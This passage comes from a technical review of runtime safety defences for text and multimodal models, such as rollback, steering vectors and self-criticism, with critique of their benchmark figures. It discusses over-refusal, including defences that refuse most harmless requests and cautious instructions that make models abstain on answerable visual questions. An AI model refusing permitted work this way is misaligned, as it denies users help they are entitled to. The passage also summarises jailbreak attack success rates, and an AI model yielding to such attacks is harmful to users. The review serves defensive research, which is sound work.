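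The assumption that retries are independent is doubtful. Each retry starts from the same request and earlier text, and CARE's settings restrict sampling to the 20 most probable tokens, or fewer if a smaller set already covers 80% of the probability. If no safe continuation starts with one of those tokens, further retries can't find one. If one flagged answer in five always gets a safe retry and the other four never do, the success rate is 20% after one retry and still 20% after five. The average delay is consistent with this pattern. Plain retries added 66.15 wait tokens, or 0.65 retries, per question, close to the 0.61 retries expected if the 12.28% of answers that were harmful had each used all five.

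*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, a method that scores each step of a multimodal model's written reasoning before accepting it. On three models, even the best of 20 ordinary samples stayed below the safety threshold. With "Wait, think safely" inserted first, two samples were enough to reach it. Inserting "Wait, think again" didn't work, so the pause alone didn't explain the improvement.

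SafeThink reduced the attack success rate on one model, R1-Onevision, from 69.07% to 5.65% on a set of harmful image requests. Correcting the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. Ghosal and colleagues chose the corrective phrase using 500 examples from the four benchmarks they also used to test the method, which may slightly inflate the results.

### Having the model criticise its own draft

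CARE's main method, which Hu and colleagues call introspection, also changes the context before the retry. The system shows the model the question and the flagged answer and asks it for a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism goes into the empty buffer, and the model continues from it. The table shows the effects of the instruction and the opening phrase separately. Quality is the win rate against GPT-4o.

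| What fills the buffer after an alarm | Harmful answers (%) | Quality (%) | Wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 10.06 | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Opening phrase, then ordinary text | 6.09 | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Self-criticism without the phrase | 5.79 | 54.72 | 58.26 |
| Self-criticism with the phrase | 4.53 | 55.95 | 57.06 |

The fixed phrase provides most of the benefit and doesn't require the model to evaluate anything. At 50 tokens a second, the average wait with full introspection is 1.14 seconds, slightly less than with plain retries because full introspection needs fewer attempts.

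The safety figures are probably too favourable because the same guard triggers the retries and judges the final answers, so any harm it misses is neither corrected nor counted. The remaining 4.53% is presumably mostly answers that ran out of retries, since CARE then lets the model continue. Hu and colleagues suggest a fixed refusal for these cases as future work, but a builder should include one from the start.

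They also describe the process as invisible to the user, but the self-criticism becomes part of the answer. In one example, the model apologises three times to a user who asks how to find out where a girl he likes lives. An apology for text the user never saw is confusing, and it would be worse after a false alarm.

A guard that reacts too early is likely to raise false alarms. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) replaces the larger guard in CARE with Qwen3Guard-Stream, so frequent checks take much less compute. On Qwen3-4B, again with text only, this raised a safety score from 47.5 to 85.7, with 70.1 wait tokens. But Fang and colleagues observed early alarms with a larger version of this guard, and each such alarm would make CARE discard 40 tokens of acceptable text.

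Hu and colleagues found that a longer buffer improved safety more than extra retries did. With a 20-token buffer and up to 28 retries, harmful answers levelled off at around 4.5%. With a single retry and longer buffers, they fell to about 1% at 120 wait tokens. The second result is hard to interpret because the longest buffer was 60 tokens. By the formula above, an average of 120 wait tokens means one retry for every question, including the great majority that would have received harmless answers anyway. Perhaps the retry limit applied to each alarm rather than each answer. It is plausible that a longer buffer helps more than extra retries, but another test is needed to measure how much more.

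### SafeSpec: rolling back a drafted step

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines rollback with speculative decoding, but tests only text models. In the main setup, Qwen3-1.7B drafts one step of the answer, and Qwen3-32B scores its quality from 0 to 9. In the same pass, a small classifier scores the step's safety from the large model's hidden state at the end of the step.

If the safety score is below 0.4, the system deletes the step and inserts a reflection prompt, an instruction to check whether the text is harmful and refuse if it is. The small model then writes 20 candidates, and the system keeps the safest. If a step is safe but scores below 9 for quality, the large model rewrites it.

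| Version, on Qwen3-32B | Successful attacks (%) | Harmless XSTest questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65 | 1 |
| 20 candidates, no reflection prompt | 44 | 6 |
| Reflection prompt, one candidate | 27 | 8 |
| Full method | 7 | 10 |
| Refusal at the first alarm | 1 | 73 |

Again, changing the context matters more than sampling repeatedly. Without the reflection prompt, 44% of attacks still succeeded, even though 20 candidates would include a safe one 99% of the time if each had an independent 20% chance of being safe.

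The last row is Xu and colleagues' main argument for rewriting instead of refusing, since a false alarm then affects only one step and not the whole answer. But it conflicts with another of their figures. The classifier would have to flag roughly two-thirds of XSTest questions or more for 73% to be refused at the first alarm, yet they report an average of only 0.32 alarms per question. One of the two figures must be wrong or come from a different setup. The classifier's training data also included 50 other XSTest questions and prompts made with one of the seven attacks in the test, so it may do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

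On ordinary reasoning problems, SafeSpec ran 2.06 times as fast as the large model alone. Drafting without the safety check was 2.14 times as fast, so an operator who already uses this kind of drafting would lose about 4% of their drafting speed by adding the check. Under attack, SafeSpec averaged 3.81 alarms per request and ran at 0.87 times the large model's speed.

### Letting the model decide how much to delete

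A block of fixed length rarely matches the text that needs to be deleted. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) trains a text model to write a special token that means "delete the last *X* tokens". Each training example is a good answer with a harmful passage inserted, so the correct *X* and the correct continuation are known. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for a successful correction and −0.5 for an unnecessary one.

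An attack that places harmful text in the middle of the model's answer succeeded 81% of the time on the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The success rate fell to 5% after training on the examples alone and to 3% after reinforcement learning as well.

Here the deletion affects only what the user sees. The harmful passage stays in the key-value cache, and the model has to learn to continue safely despite it. The display also needs a buffer at least as long as the deletion, or the user will already have read part of the passage.

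### Using the text-only designs with images

| Method | What it checks | Flagged text | What changes before the new text | Tested with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | Picture and whole answer | Deleted | Safe opening, then best of five sentences | Yes |
| Safety Reminder | Answer, every 16 tokens | Kept | Learned soft prompt | Yes |
| SafeRI | Answer, every token | Kept | Extra trained weights | Yes |
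| SafeThink | Each reasoning step | Deleted | "Wait, think safely" | Yes |
| CARE | Answer, every 20 tokens | Deleted | Self-criticism | No |
| SafeSpec | Each drafted step | Deleted | Reflection prompt, then best of 20 | No |
| Backtracking model (Sel and colleagues) | The model's own judgement | Hidden from the user, kept in the cache | Nothing; the model is already trained | No |

Rollback should carry over easily, since the cache already holds the picture. Detection is harder because CARE's guard checks whether an answer is an instance of the behaviour named in the user's question. If the question is "how to make this item?" and the picture shows a bomb, the question names no harmful behaviour. A multimodal version of CARE would need a guard that takes the picture as input, or one like ETA's reward model that evaluates the answer without the question. The self-criticism prompt would also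 need the picture.

SafeSpec's classifier would be easier to adapt to images because the hidden states it uses would already contain information from the image. But Xu and colleagues trained it only on text, so a developer would have to retrain it on answers to image requests and use a small drafting model that can process images.

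## Measuring safety, over-refusal and speed

Most of the results so far come from the groups that built the defences, and each group chose its own judge, prompts and settings. Those choices can affect the results as much as the defence does. Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 42.8% of FigStep's typeset requests in Zeng and colleagues' tests of SafeSteer, 58.6% in the ETA paper, 62.4% in the ShiftDC paper and 76.0% in the CoCA paper. Gao and colleagues measured 42.7% with CoCA switched on, almost the same as the SafeSteer paper's figure without a defence.

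A builder therefore has to run every candidate defence in one set-up. A workable procedure is:

1. Fix the model version, system prompt, temperature and maximum answer length, and use them for every defence and for the undefended model.
2. Keep the examples that trained the probe or vector out of every test, including tests of usefulness.
3. Test harmful requests as text, as generated pictures and as rendered words, and report each type separately.
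4. Test ordinary harmless requests and also harmless requests that look alarming.
5. Have a judge model read every answer, and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.
6. Remove each part of the defence in turn, and replace any steering vector with a random one of the same length.
7. Time harmless and harmful requests separately.

### SafeSteer's main results

Zeng and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 128 tokens per answer. Besides FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, they tested safety on VLGuard, which has one set of unsafe instructions with safe pictures and another of unsafe pictures. They used LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, to judge the answers, except on MM-SafetyBench, which has its own judging prompts. To measure usefulness, they counted refusals of VLGuard's safe instructions with safe pictures and used GPT-4 to score the answers to MM-Vet.

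The comparison methods were ECSO, MLLM-Protector and MRD. MRD is a prompting method that analyses the risks in a request and adds the resulting observations to the prompt. Lower values are better in every column of the table except MM-Vet.

| Model | Defence | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | VLGuard, unsafe picture | VLGuard, unsafe text | MM-Vet | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 37.62 | 42.80 | 15.38 | 2.69 | 31.00 | 15.77 |
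| | ECSO | 26.59 | 25.40 | 12.04 | 1.08 | 27.90 | 16.67 |
| | MLLM-Protector | 35.15 | 34.40 | 16.06 | 1.08 | 22.40 | 22.22 |
| | MRD | 38.31 | 40.20 | 15.61 | 2.51 | 30.30 | 17.56 |
| | SafeSteer | 30.37 | 23.40 | 8.60 | 0.90 | 27.60 | 13.98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 15.13 | 35.20 | 3.85 | 0.54 | 57.50 | 21.33 |
| | ECSO | 12.65 | 25.40 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 16.10 | 21.33 |
| | MLLM-Protector | 8.02 | 14.60 | 2.71 | 0.54 | 39.00 | 24.19 |
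| | MRD | 12.86 | 49.60 | 3.85 | 0.90 | 55.80 | 21.33 |
| | SafeSteer | 1.75 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 52.20 | 15.41 |
| Qwen3-VL | None | 2.73 | 12.60 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 46.60 | 22.22 |
| | ECSO | 2.85 | 13.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 47.50 | 21.15 |
| | MLLM-Protector | 1.32 | 11.20 | 1.13 | 0.00 | 41.90 | 25.63 |
| | MRD | 2.39 | 6.60 | 1.13 | 0.00 | 53.30 | 21.15 |
| | SafeSteer | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 56.00 | 11.29 |

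The abstract gives the safety improvement as "up to 33.40%", which is the percentage-point drop for Qwen2.5-VL on FigStep, from 35.2% to 1.8%. The results section mistakenly calls the same number an average improvement over the baselines. Across all 12 combinations of model and safety test, the average drop from the undefended model is 8.4 points. The average is low partly because the undefended Qwen models already do well on several tests.

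SafeSteer has the best safety score in most columns, but ECSO does better on MM-SafetyBench with LLaVA, at 26.59% against 30.37%. The two are close on FigStep with LLaVA, where ECSO let through 127 harmful answers out of 500 and SafeSteer 117. For a rate *p* measured on *n* requests, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or about 1.9 points for each of these rates, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. The drop on Qwen2.5-VL, from 176 harmful answers to nine, could not.

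A score of zero also needs an error margin. If *n* requests produce no harmful answers, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, because a model with that rate would give no harmful answers in about 5% of such tests. VLGuard's percentages are consistent with a set of 558 unsafe instructions, so the zeros in that column are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

The MM-SafetyBench column averages three types of request, one of which is harmful text with a blank image. On LLaVA, SafeSteer reduced the rate of harmful answers from 50.13% to 36.58% when the image showed rendered words, but only from 38.65% to 36.24% when it was a generated picture. The average obscures how little SafeSteer helped with generated pictures, which its alignment vector is meant to address.

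### What each part contributes

Zeng and colleagues also removed each part of SafeSteer in turn. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench.

| Model | No defence | Alignment vector only | Resampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.62 | 35.09 | 35.55 | 30.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 15.13 | 2.65 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.73 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 0.69 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, either the vector or resampling alone gives more than 90% of the improvement, so a developer could use just one and lose less than a point of safety. On Qwen3-VL, the vector alone removes 0.23 points and resampling alone removes 0.11, but together they remove 2.04. On LLaVA, too, the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

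This would make sense if the vector brings refusal tokens into the candidate set and resampling then picks them. Qwen2.5-VL may already have refusals among its candidates. Qwen3-VL refuses nearly every request, and the few it still answers may be those where no refusal ranks high enough for resampling to pick it.

The Qwen2.5-VL rows contain an error. They list the same rate for rendered words, 11.39%, with no defence, with only the vector and with only resampling. If that were right, the averages for the last two would be 5.69% and 5.24%, not the printed 2.65% and 2.50%. The repeated 11.39% is probably a copy of the undefended figure. Even with the higher averages, each part alone would give more than 70% of the improvement.

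Zeng and colleagues' results don't support their claim that resampling mainly helps with harmful text and the vector with harmful pictures. On LLaVA, removing the vector raised the rate of harmful answers to generated pictures from 36.24% to 36.61%, while removing resampling raised it to 38.31%. For harmful text, removing the vector had the larger effect, raising the rate from 18.29% to 21.99%, compared with 20.10% without resampling. On Qwen2.5-VL, resampling again mattered more for pictures, and on Qwen3-VL the two parts mattered about equally.

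The ablation also lacks a random vector of the same length, the control that Yin and colleagues used in their audit, so it doesn't show that the vector's direction matters.

### Testing usefulness on fresh questions

SafeSteer tests usefulness on MM-Vet, which has 218 questions, and the probe's 200 harmless training examples also come from MM-Vet. If those examples are all different, only 18 of the test questions were new to the probe.

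This mainly inflates the gate's results. The gate has learned that these questions are harmless, so it should almost never add the alignment vector to them, and the test can't show how often it would wrongly do so on unfamiliar requests. Resampling has no gate and probably causes most of the drop in MM-Vet scores, from 31.0 to 27.6 on LLaVA and from 57.5 to 52.2 on Qwen2.5-VL. With 218 questions, the standard error of a score can be as high as 3.4 points, so LLaVA's drop alone is weak evidence of damage. Running the same questions several times would reduce the part of the error that comes from sampling answers at random.

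On Qwen3-VL, the score rose from 46.6 to 56.0 with the defence. A defence that only changes token choices and adds a vector to harmful inputs is unlikely to improve a model's visual perception, so the undefended score is probably too low. *Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 56.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its Qwen2.5-VL score nearly matches the other group's, but its Qwen3-VL score is 13.5 points higher than the undefended 46.6.

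The 128-token limit is a likely cause. It allows roughly 100 words, so a model that explains its reasoning first would lose marks if it were cut off before giving the answer. Any defence that shortens responses would then appear to make the model more capable. MRD, which only changes the prompt, also raised the Qwen3-VL score, to 53.3. Repeating the test with a limit of 1,000 tokens would show whether the gain remains.

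A short limit on response length can also distort safety scores. If a model declines for 100 words, then writes "However" and gives the instructions, a test that cuts the response off before "However" would score it as safe. Tests should use the same limit as the service.

### Measuring over-refusal

SafeSteer reduced refusals of VLGuard's harmless requests on all three models. On Qwen3-VL, the refusal rate fell from 22.22% to 11.29%, or from about 124 refusals to 63. This is surprising because the method tends to favour refusal tokens.

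Zeng and colleagues argue that correcting only the unsafe paths avoids needless changes to harmless answers. That could explain why refusals didn't rise, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell. The drop may instead come from the counting method, which matches patterns such as "I'm sorry". Resampling may have replaced the stock apology with a different opening without making the answer more helpful. The patterns may also match remarks such as "I'm sorry, the date isn't visible", which would help explain why undefended models seem to refuse 16% to 22% of ordinary requests. Someone could settle this in an afternoon by reading all 187 matched answers from Qwen3-VL.

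The scores for the competing methods also need checking. On Qwen2.5-VL, the refusal rate is exactly 21.33% with no defence, with ECSO and with MRD. ECSO may have returned the original answers unchanged, but MRD alters the prompt, so an identical rate would be unlikely, especially at a temperature of 1.0.

A more important gap is that VLGuard's harmless set consists of ordinary requests. Over-refusal is most likely when a harmless request looks alarming, like those in XSTest for text and MOSSBench for images. Liu and colleagues tested AdaShield-Adapt, which selects stricter or looser safety instructions based on estimated risk, on MSSBench's household-assistant cases. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-32B, with every wrong response to a safe case counted as a refusal.

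| Defence | Dangerous cases refused (%) | Safe cases refused (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| AdaShield-Adapt | 84.4 | 71.1 | 13.3 |
| SafeCoDe | 35.6 | 6.7 | 28.9 |

AdaShield-Adapt refused almost everything, so a test with only dangerous cases would rank it far ahead, even though SafeCoDe was much better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates is a useful single number, but it weights both kinds of mistake equally. Harmless requests to a general assistant vastly outnumber harmful ones, and a 71% refusal rate would make it unusable whatever the gap, so it is better to report both rates.

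A defence that uses a stronger model should be compared with a simpler use of that model. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o read each finished answer and rewrite it if it was unsafe. On Qwen3-VL-32B, this raised accuracy on MSSBench from 53.39% to 60.75%, compared with 64.96% for SafeCoDe. With GPT-4o rewriting, 18.40% of MOSSBench's harmless requests were still refused, compared with 6.33% for SafeCoDe. These results are reasonable evidence that intervening during decoding added something beyond GPT-4o's judgement.

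### How the judge changes the result

Yin and colleagues measured refusals in two ways. They searched the start of each answer for refusal phrases from a word list, and they used a judge model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to label each answer as a refusal or as compliance. With no defence applied, the word search detected refusals in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and layer, while the judge detected them in 81% to 95%.

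The two methods agreed on only 43% of labels. Agreement this low is almost unavoidable when their overall refusal rates differ so much. If one method labels 20% of answers as refusals and the other labels 90%, they can agree on at most 30% of answers.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from answers that change the subject or just describe the picture, which contain no refusal phrase but don't help with anything harmful. The judge may also rate some harmful answers as safe, and only human labels could show which method is more accurate.

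The audit's main finding held after the change of method, with the image-conditioning shift still beating a random vector in 13 of the 15 model-layer pairs. The average gain measured by the judge was smaller, at 8 points, but could still be valuable. If judged refusals rose from 88% to 96%, the number of compliant answers would fall by two-thirds.

Wang and colleagues combine the two methods. Their test counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase on a list, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a judge model checks only the remaining answers. An apology followed by complete instructions would therefore count as safe, which is a serious flaw in a test of defences that work by inserting apologies. LlamaGuard-3 is a better choice in this respect, but if the judge receives only text, it may miss harm that depends on the picture.

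Judge errors matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a judge catches a share *t* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. If it flags a share *q* of all answers, the true rate of harmful answers is

$$p = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

If *t* were 90% and *f* were 1%, Qwen3-VL's undefended rate of 2.73% on MM-SafetyBench would correspond to a true rate of about 1.9%. SafeSteer's 0.69% would be indistinguishable from zero, because the judge's false alarms alone should produce about 1%. A builder can estimate *t* and *f* by labelling a few hundred answers by hand. The sample should include defended and undefended answers, because a judge may make different mistakes on each.

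### Retests by other groups

Researchers who retest a competing method can correct overly optimistic results, but they have little incentive to tune that method well. ECSO and MLLM-Protector both look weaker in Zeng and colleagues' table than their designs would suggest. MLLM-Protector increased refusals of harmless requests on every model and lowered MM-Vet scores by 5 to 19 points, presumably because its detector flagged good answers and its rewriter then replaced them. ECSO helped LLaVA considerably but did not help Qwen3-VL on FigStep or MM-SafetyBench.

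Wang and colleagues also found that ECSO and CoCA barely helped Qwen3-VL-8B. On the JailbreakV-28K benchmark, the average attack success rate was 18.81% with no defence, 18.16% with ECSO and 18.08% with CoCA. The rate fell to 5.07% with ShiftDC and 2.58% with their own method, which adds the embeddings of words for dangers, such as "violence", to the few visual tokens that most resemble them.

This test was a poor match for ECSO, which replaces the image with a caption. The attack is mainly in the text, which captioning does not change, and the images may be noise or blank. Jailbreak templates succeeded 48% to 57% of the time against the undefended model, while the other kinds of text succeeded less than 3% of the time.

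The system prompt may have made CoCA less effective. It gave every model in these tests a long list of safety rules and a ready-made refusal. CoCA amplifies the change that an added safety sentence makes to the logits, and that change may be very small when the prompt already contains many safety rules.

The numbers are also doubtful. In the same paper's MM-SafetyBench tables, CoCA's attack success rates are almost exactly 0.90 times the undefended rates across categories and models. ECSO's are 0.92 times the undefended rates, and ShiftDC's are 0.30 times. Separate measurements would not produce such constant ratios. In one malware category, the undefended rate of 2.27% fits one harmful answer out of 44, so CoCA's 2.04% would correspond to 0.9 harmful answers, which is not a possible count.

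The JailbreakV-28K results don't follow a constant ratio, but some also don't match whole numbers of answers. The undefended model's rates of 1.35% and 2.70% match one and two answers out of 74, but CoCA's rates of 1.2% and 2.4% don't match any whole number of answers. CoCA's rates could be averages over several runs. The test is only weak evidence against CoCA until someone repeats it. The finding on ECSO is somewhat stronger because Zeng and colleagues found the same thing with different benchmarks.

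Liu and colleagues, who retested Immune, describe it as retrieving safety examples from a small memory to guide the answer, but the published method scores possible continuations with a reward model. Their MSSBench accuracy for Qwen3-VL-32B, 54.26% with Immune and 53.39% with no defence, may therefore be weak evidence of how well the published method works.

Before comparing their method with another, developers should reproduce at least one of the other method's published results on the original model and benchmark. ECSO, for example, lowered Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score from 57.5 to 16.1 in Zeng and colleagues' test, but only from 56.9 to 49.6 in Wang and colleagues'. At least one of those set-ups probably has a fault, and reproducing a published ECSO result would help explain the difference.

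### What the extra passes cost

On Qwen2.5-VL, the undefended model wrote 97.89 tokens a second and SafeSteer wrote 92.97. MRD managed 59.17, MLLM-Protector 47.39 and ECSO 29.00. The slowdown is easier to interpret as a number of extra passes through the model. If *v*₀ is the undefended speed and *v* the defended one, an answer of *N* tokens takes as long as it would with

$$N\left(\frac{v_0}{v}-1\right)$$

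additional ordinary passes. For SafeSteer and 128 tokens, that is about seven.

RDS, the text-only predecessor, is much slower when it scores candidates with full passes. Zeng, Shang and colleagues measured its speed on five models, with and without the small predictive head. The table gives speeds in tokens per second, and its last column applies the formula to the version with full passes.

| Model | No defence | RDS, full passes | RDS, predictive head | Extra passes per 128 tokens, without the head |
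|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 41.68 | 21.25 | 73.17 | 123 |
| Vicuna-13B | 31.74 | 16.85 | 78.29 | 113 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.30 | 21.04 | 97.77 | 129 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.77 | 22.25 | 69.98 | 95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 34.61 | 20.39 | 73.46 | 89 |

Without the head, RDS runs at 50% to 59% of normal speed, so it adds roughly the time of one pass to each token, rather than one pass for each candidate. This is probably because the graphics processor handles all the candidates together. In a small batch, the processor spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and it can reuse the same weights for every candidate.

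SafeSteer is faster mainly because it protects only the opening of the answer. At RDS's rate of 0.7 to 1 extra pass per protected token, seven extra passes would cover seven to ten steps. Zeng and colleagues tried only multiples of five, so the speed test probably protected five or ten steps. Protecting all 128 tokens would slow SafeSteer about as much as it slows RDS without the head.

Careful programming could remove most of this overhead. The pass that scores the chosen candidate also computes the logits for the next step, so the system doesn't need to process that token again.

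RDS runs about twice as fast as the undefended models because its predictive head uses one small decoder layer for work that the full model would normally do. The defence itself doesn't add speed, so a fair comparison would give the undefended model the same head and check its answers as well as its speed.

Small differences in speed may also be noise. In the RDS tests, Self-Reminder, which only adds text to the prompt, ran 18% faster than undefended Qwen2. A longer prompt can't speed up a model, so something else must have varied between the runs. SafeSteer's 5% slowdown is smaller than that 18% difference, so the timing needs to be repeated before a builder relies on it.

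### Timing the service that people will use

How much a defence slows a model down depends on how many of the requests are harmful. In Zeng and colleagues' speed test of SafeSteer, ECSO took 3.4 times as long per token as the undefended model. In the SafeCLIP paper, it took 3.1 times as long on harmful requests but only 1.25 times as long on harmless ones, so the SafeSteer test probably used mostly harmful requests. If 99% of requests were harmless, the SafeCLIP figures imply that ECSO would take just over 25% longer than the undefended model on average. SafeSteer would still be faster than ECSO, but by roughly a fifth instead of a factor of three.

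The relative slowdown also depends on answer length. Seven extra passes add 5% to the decoding time of a 128-token answer and 23% to that of a 30-token one. They all come at the beginning, so they delay the first words the user sees. Tokens per second also leaves out the prefill, which can account for most of the total time when an image takes up hundreds of tokens. A test should record the time to the first visible word and the total time, for short and long answers.

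Wang and colleagues measured total time. An average request took 2.35 seconds with no defence, 3.62 with ShiftDC and 5.12 with CoCA. CoCA's 118% overhead is close to the doubling in Immune's tests, as expected for a method that runs every step twice.

Resampling may slow a busy server more than it slows a test with one user. If the server handles 64 conversations in one batch, five candidates for each make 320 branches, and the processor may not have spare capacity for them. The speed test should use as many simultaneous users as the builder expects.

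### Memory, calibration and access to weights

The probe and alignment vector take up almost no memory. The probe reduces to one direction and an offset. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probe and the vector each need about 4,096 numbers, or 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision.

The candidate branches can use a lot of memory. For each token, LLaVA's key-value cache stores two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, or about half a megabyte. A prompt with 576 visual tokens and a short question takes roughly 300 megabytes. Copying the cache for each of five candidates raises this to 1.5 gigabytes per conversation. Letting the branches share the prompt's cache avoids nearly all of the extra memory.

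Fitting SafeSteer's probe took 0.03 hours (about two minutes), compared with 15 hours of training for MLLM-Protector. SafeSteer's time doesn't include collecting labelled requests, choosing the number of candidates and steps, or checking the judge by hand, which will take much longer. A builder has to repeat this work for each new model.

Other defences add computation in different ways that are easy to overlook. The image-conditioning correction in Yin and colleagues' audit needs an extra pass without the image for every prompt, although using a fixed average strength would avoid this. SafeCoDe needs a judge model, and Liu and colleagues trained one with 3 billion parameters in about five GPU hours. It took 0.96 seconds per MOSSBench request, compared with 3.33 for GPT-4o, but its verdicts were less accurate.

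In practice, SafeSteer also requires the model's weights. CoCA and SafeCoDe can work from logits if the provider exposes all of them and lets the developer choose every token. For a closed model without that access, ECSO can still be the practical choice, even though it answers more slowly.

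## Failures that remain after tuning

Some failures remain even after a builder with the model's weights tunes the number of candidates, the layer and the steering strength. The candidate set can contain no refusal, a steering vector can fail on other models, and an answer can refuse and then become harmful again. Other failures start outside the defence, from the model's text training, other changes the operator makes, and differences between published tests and real use.

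### Weak text safety leaves little to transfer

SafeSteer's alignment vector can transfer little safety from text to images if the model often answers harmful text requests, a limitation that Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. Other methods share this limitation. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also extracts a safety signal from harmful text and applies it to requests that combine text and images.

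Models may depend on safety mechanisms for text even without such a defence. Li and colleagues paired harmful pictures with a neutral question and suppressed the neurons that drive refusals of text. Refusals of the pictures fell by an average of 20 percentage points.

The most direct test on a weakly aligned model comes from D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. Their method, MARS, uses no harmful images. Its unit refusal direction, **d̂**, is a difference of means between harmful text prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. It also averages the states for plain images of random colours, **μ**_neutral. At one layer, and only for the first answer token, it then applies

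$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \begin{cases}\mathbf{h} + r\,\hat{\mathbf{d}} & \text{if } (\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{neutral}})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}} > 0\\ \mathbf{h} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *r* is the distance from the centred state to the nearer of the two text averages. The published version looks more gradual because it multiplies **d̂** by the size of the projection, but it then divides by the same number. A harmless request that is barely on the refusal side therefore gets a full push.

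LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33% of the harmful text prompts, so its direction came from 33 refusals. MARS still raised refusal rates from near zero by 32.1 percentage points on HADES, a set of harmful images, and by 28.1 points on ViSU, where the model captions unsafe pictures. Transferring even weak text safety therefore helps, but the model still failed to refuse about 70% of the harmful image requests, about the same share as for the text prompts. This similarity could be a coincidence, because it comes from one model and each test used different requests.

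A model's safety on text also doesn't strictly limit how safe it can become on pictures. On Qwen2.5-VL, SafeSteer's vector alone cut the rate of harmful answers to generated pictures to 4.14%, well below the undefended model's rate of 10.96% on harmful text. A vector can evidently push a picture's state past the average for harmful text, but SafeSteer's formula is unclear, so it's hard to know what happened.

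Before building a steering vector, an operator can check for this problem by running the harmful requests as plain text. If the model often gives harmful answers, that is a warning sign. Another is if it still often gives harmful answers to pictures no matter how strong the steering is.

The best available remedy is to build the vector only from prompts that the model refuses, as MARS does. SafeSteer's description doesn't mention such a filter. If a model refuses a third of harmful text requests, the other two-thirds would still go into SafeSteer's text average. If there are too few refusals to average, the model needs better text safety or a separate guard.

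Li and colleagues suggest aligning the visual representations directly instead. They argue that this is hard because visual safety is spread over at least 50 directions, compared with about five for text. Their own control experiment weakens this argument. On Qwen2.5-VL, removing one visual direction cut refusals by 30 points, compared with 5 for one random direction. Removing 50 visual directions cut them by 53 points, compared with 25 for 50 random ones. The difference is 25 points for one direction and 28 for 50, so a single visual vector may be more useful than the paper implies.

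### Refusing questions that the model could answer

A cautious model can also stop answering ordinary questions about what is in a picture. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave three models 2,000 questions from each of three visual tests. Each model answered every question twice, once with a normal instruction and once with an instruction to be "safe and cautious" and abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. "Safety" here means avoiding unsupported claims, so the study contains no harmful requests.

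Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained under the normal instruction. The cautious instruction made it abstain on 32% of questions in VQA-v2, 28% in GQA and 56% in POPE. Phi-3-Vision's abstention rate rose from 4–7% to 36–44%, while LLaVA-1.6 abstained on no more than 13% of questions. In one example, Qwen3-VL said that a bus was on the street under the normal instruction, but replied "Not visible" under the cautious one.

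Gupta and Chakraborty then tested whether the model had lost the visual information or still had it but left it out of its answers. They blurred each picture and measured how much the logit of the first answer token changed. This logit still changed when the model abstained, which shows that the picture influenced the decision to abstain. However, the first token of "Not visible" is weak evidence of whether the model had recognised the bus.

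Changing the hidden states gives stronger evidence. The researchers computed a refusal direction as the difference between the mean hidden states for abstentions and for answers, then subtracted it to suppress refusal or added it to strengthen it. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers under the cautious instruction.

| Model and test | No change | Refusal suppressed | Refusal strengthened |
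|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, VQA-v2 | 63 / 32 / 5 | 81 / 9 / 10 | 51 / 45 / 4 |
| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 53 / 28 / 19 | 63 / 5 / 32 | 45 / 39 / 16 |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 41 / 56 / 3 | 68 / 1 / 33 | 34 / 65 / 1 |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 34 / 44 / 22 | 39 / 33 / 28 | 20 / 50 / 30 |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 33 / 40 / 27 | 45 / 30 / 25 | 28 / 43 / 29 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55 / 36 / 9 | 85 / 10 / 5 | 50 / 40 / 10 |

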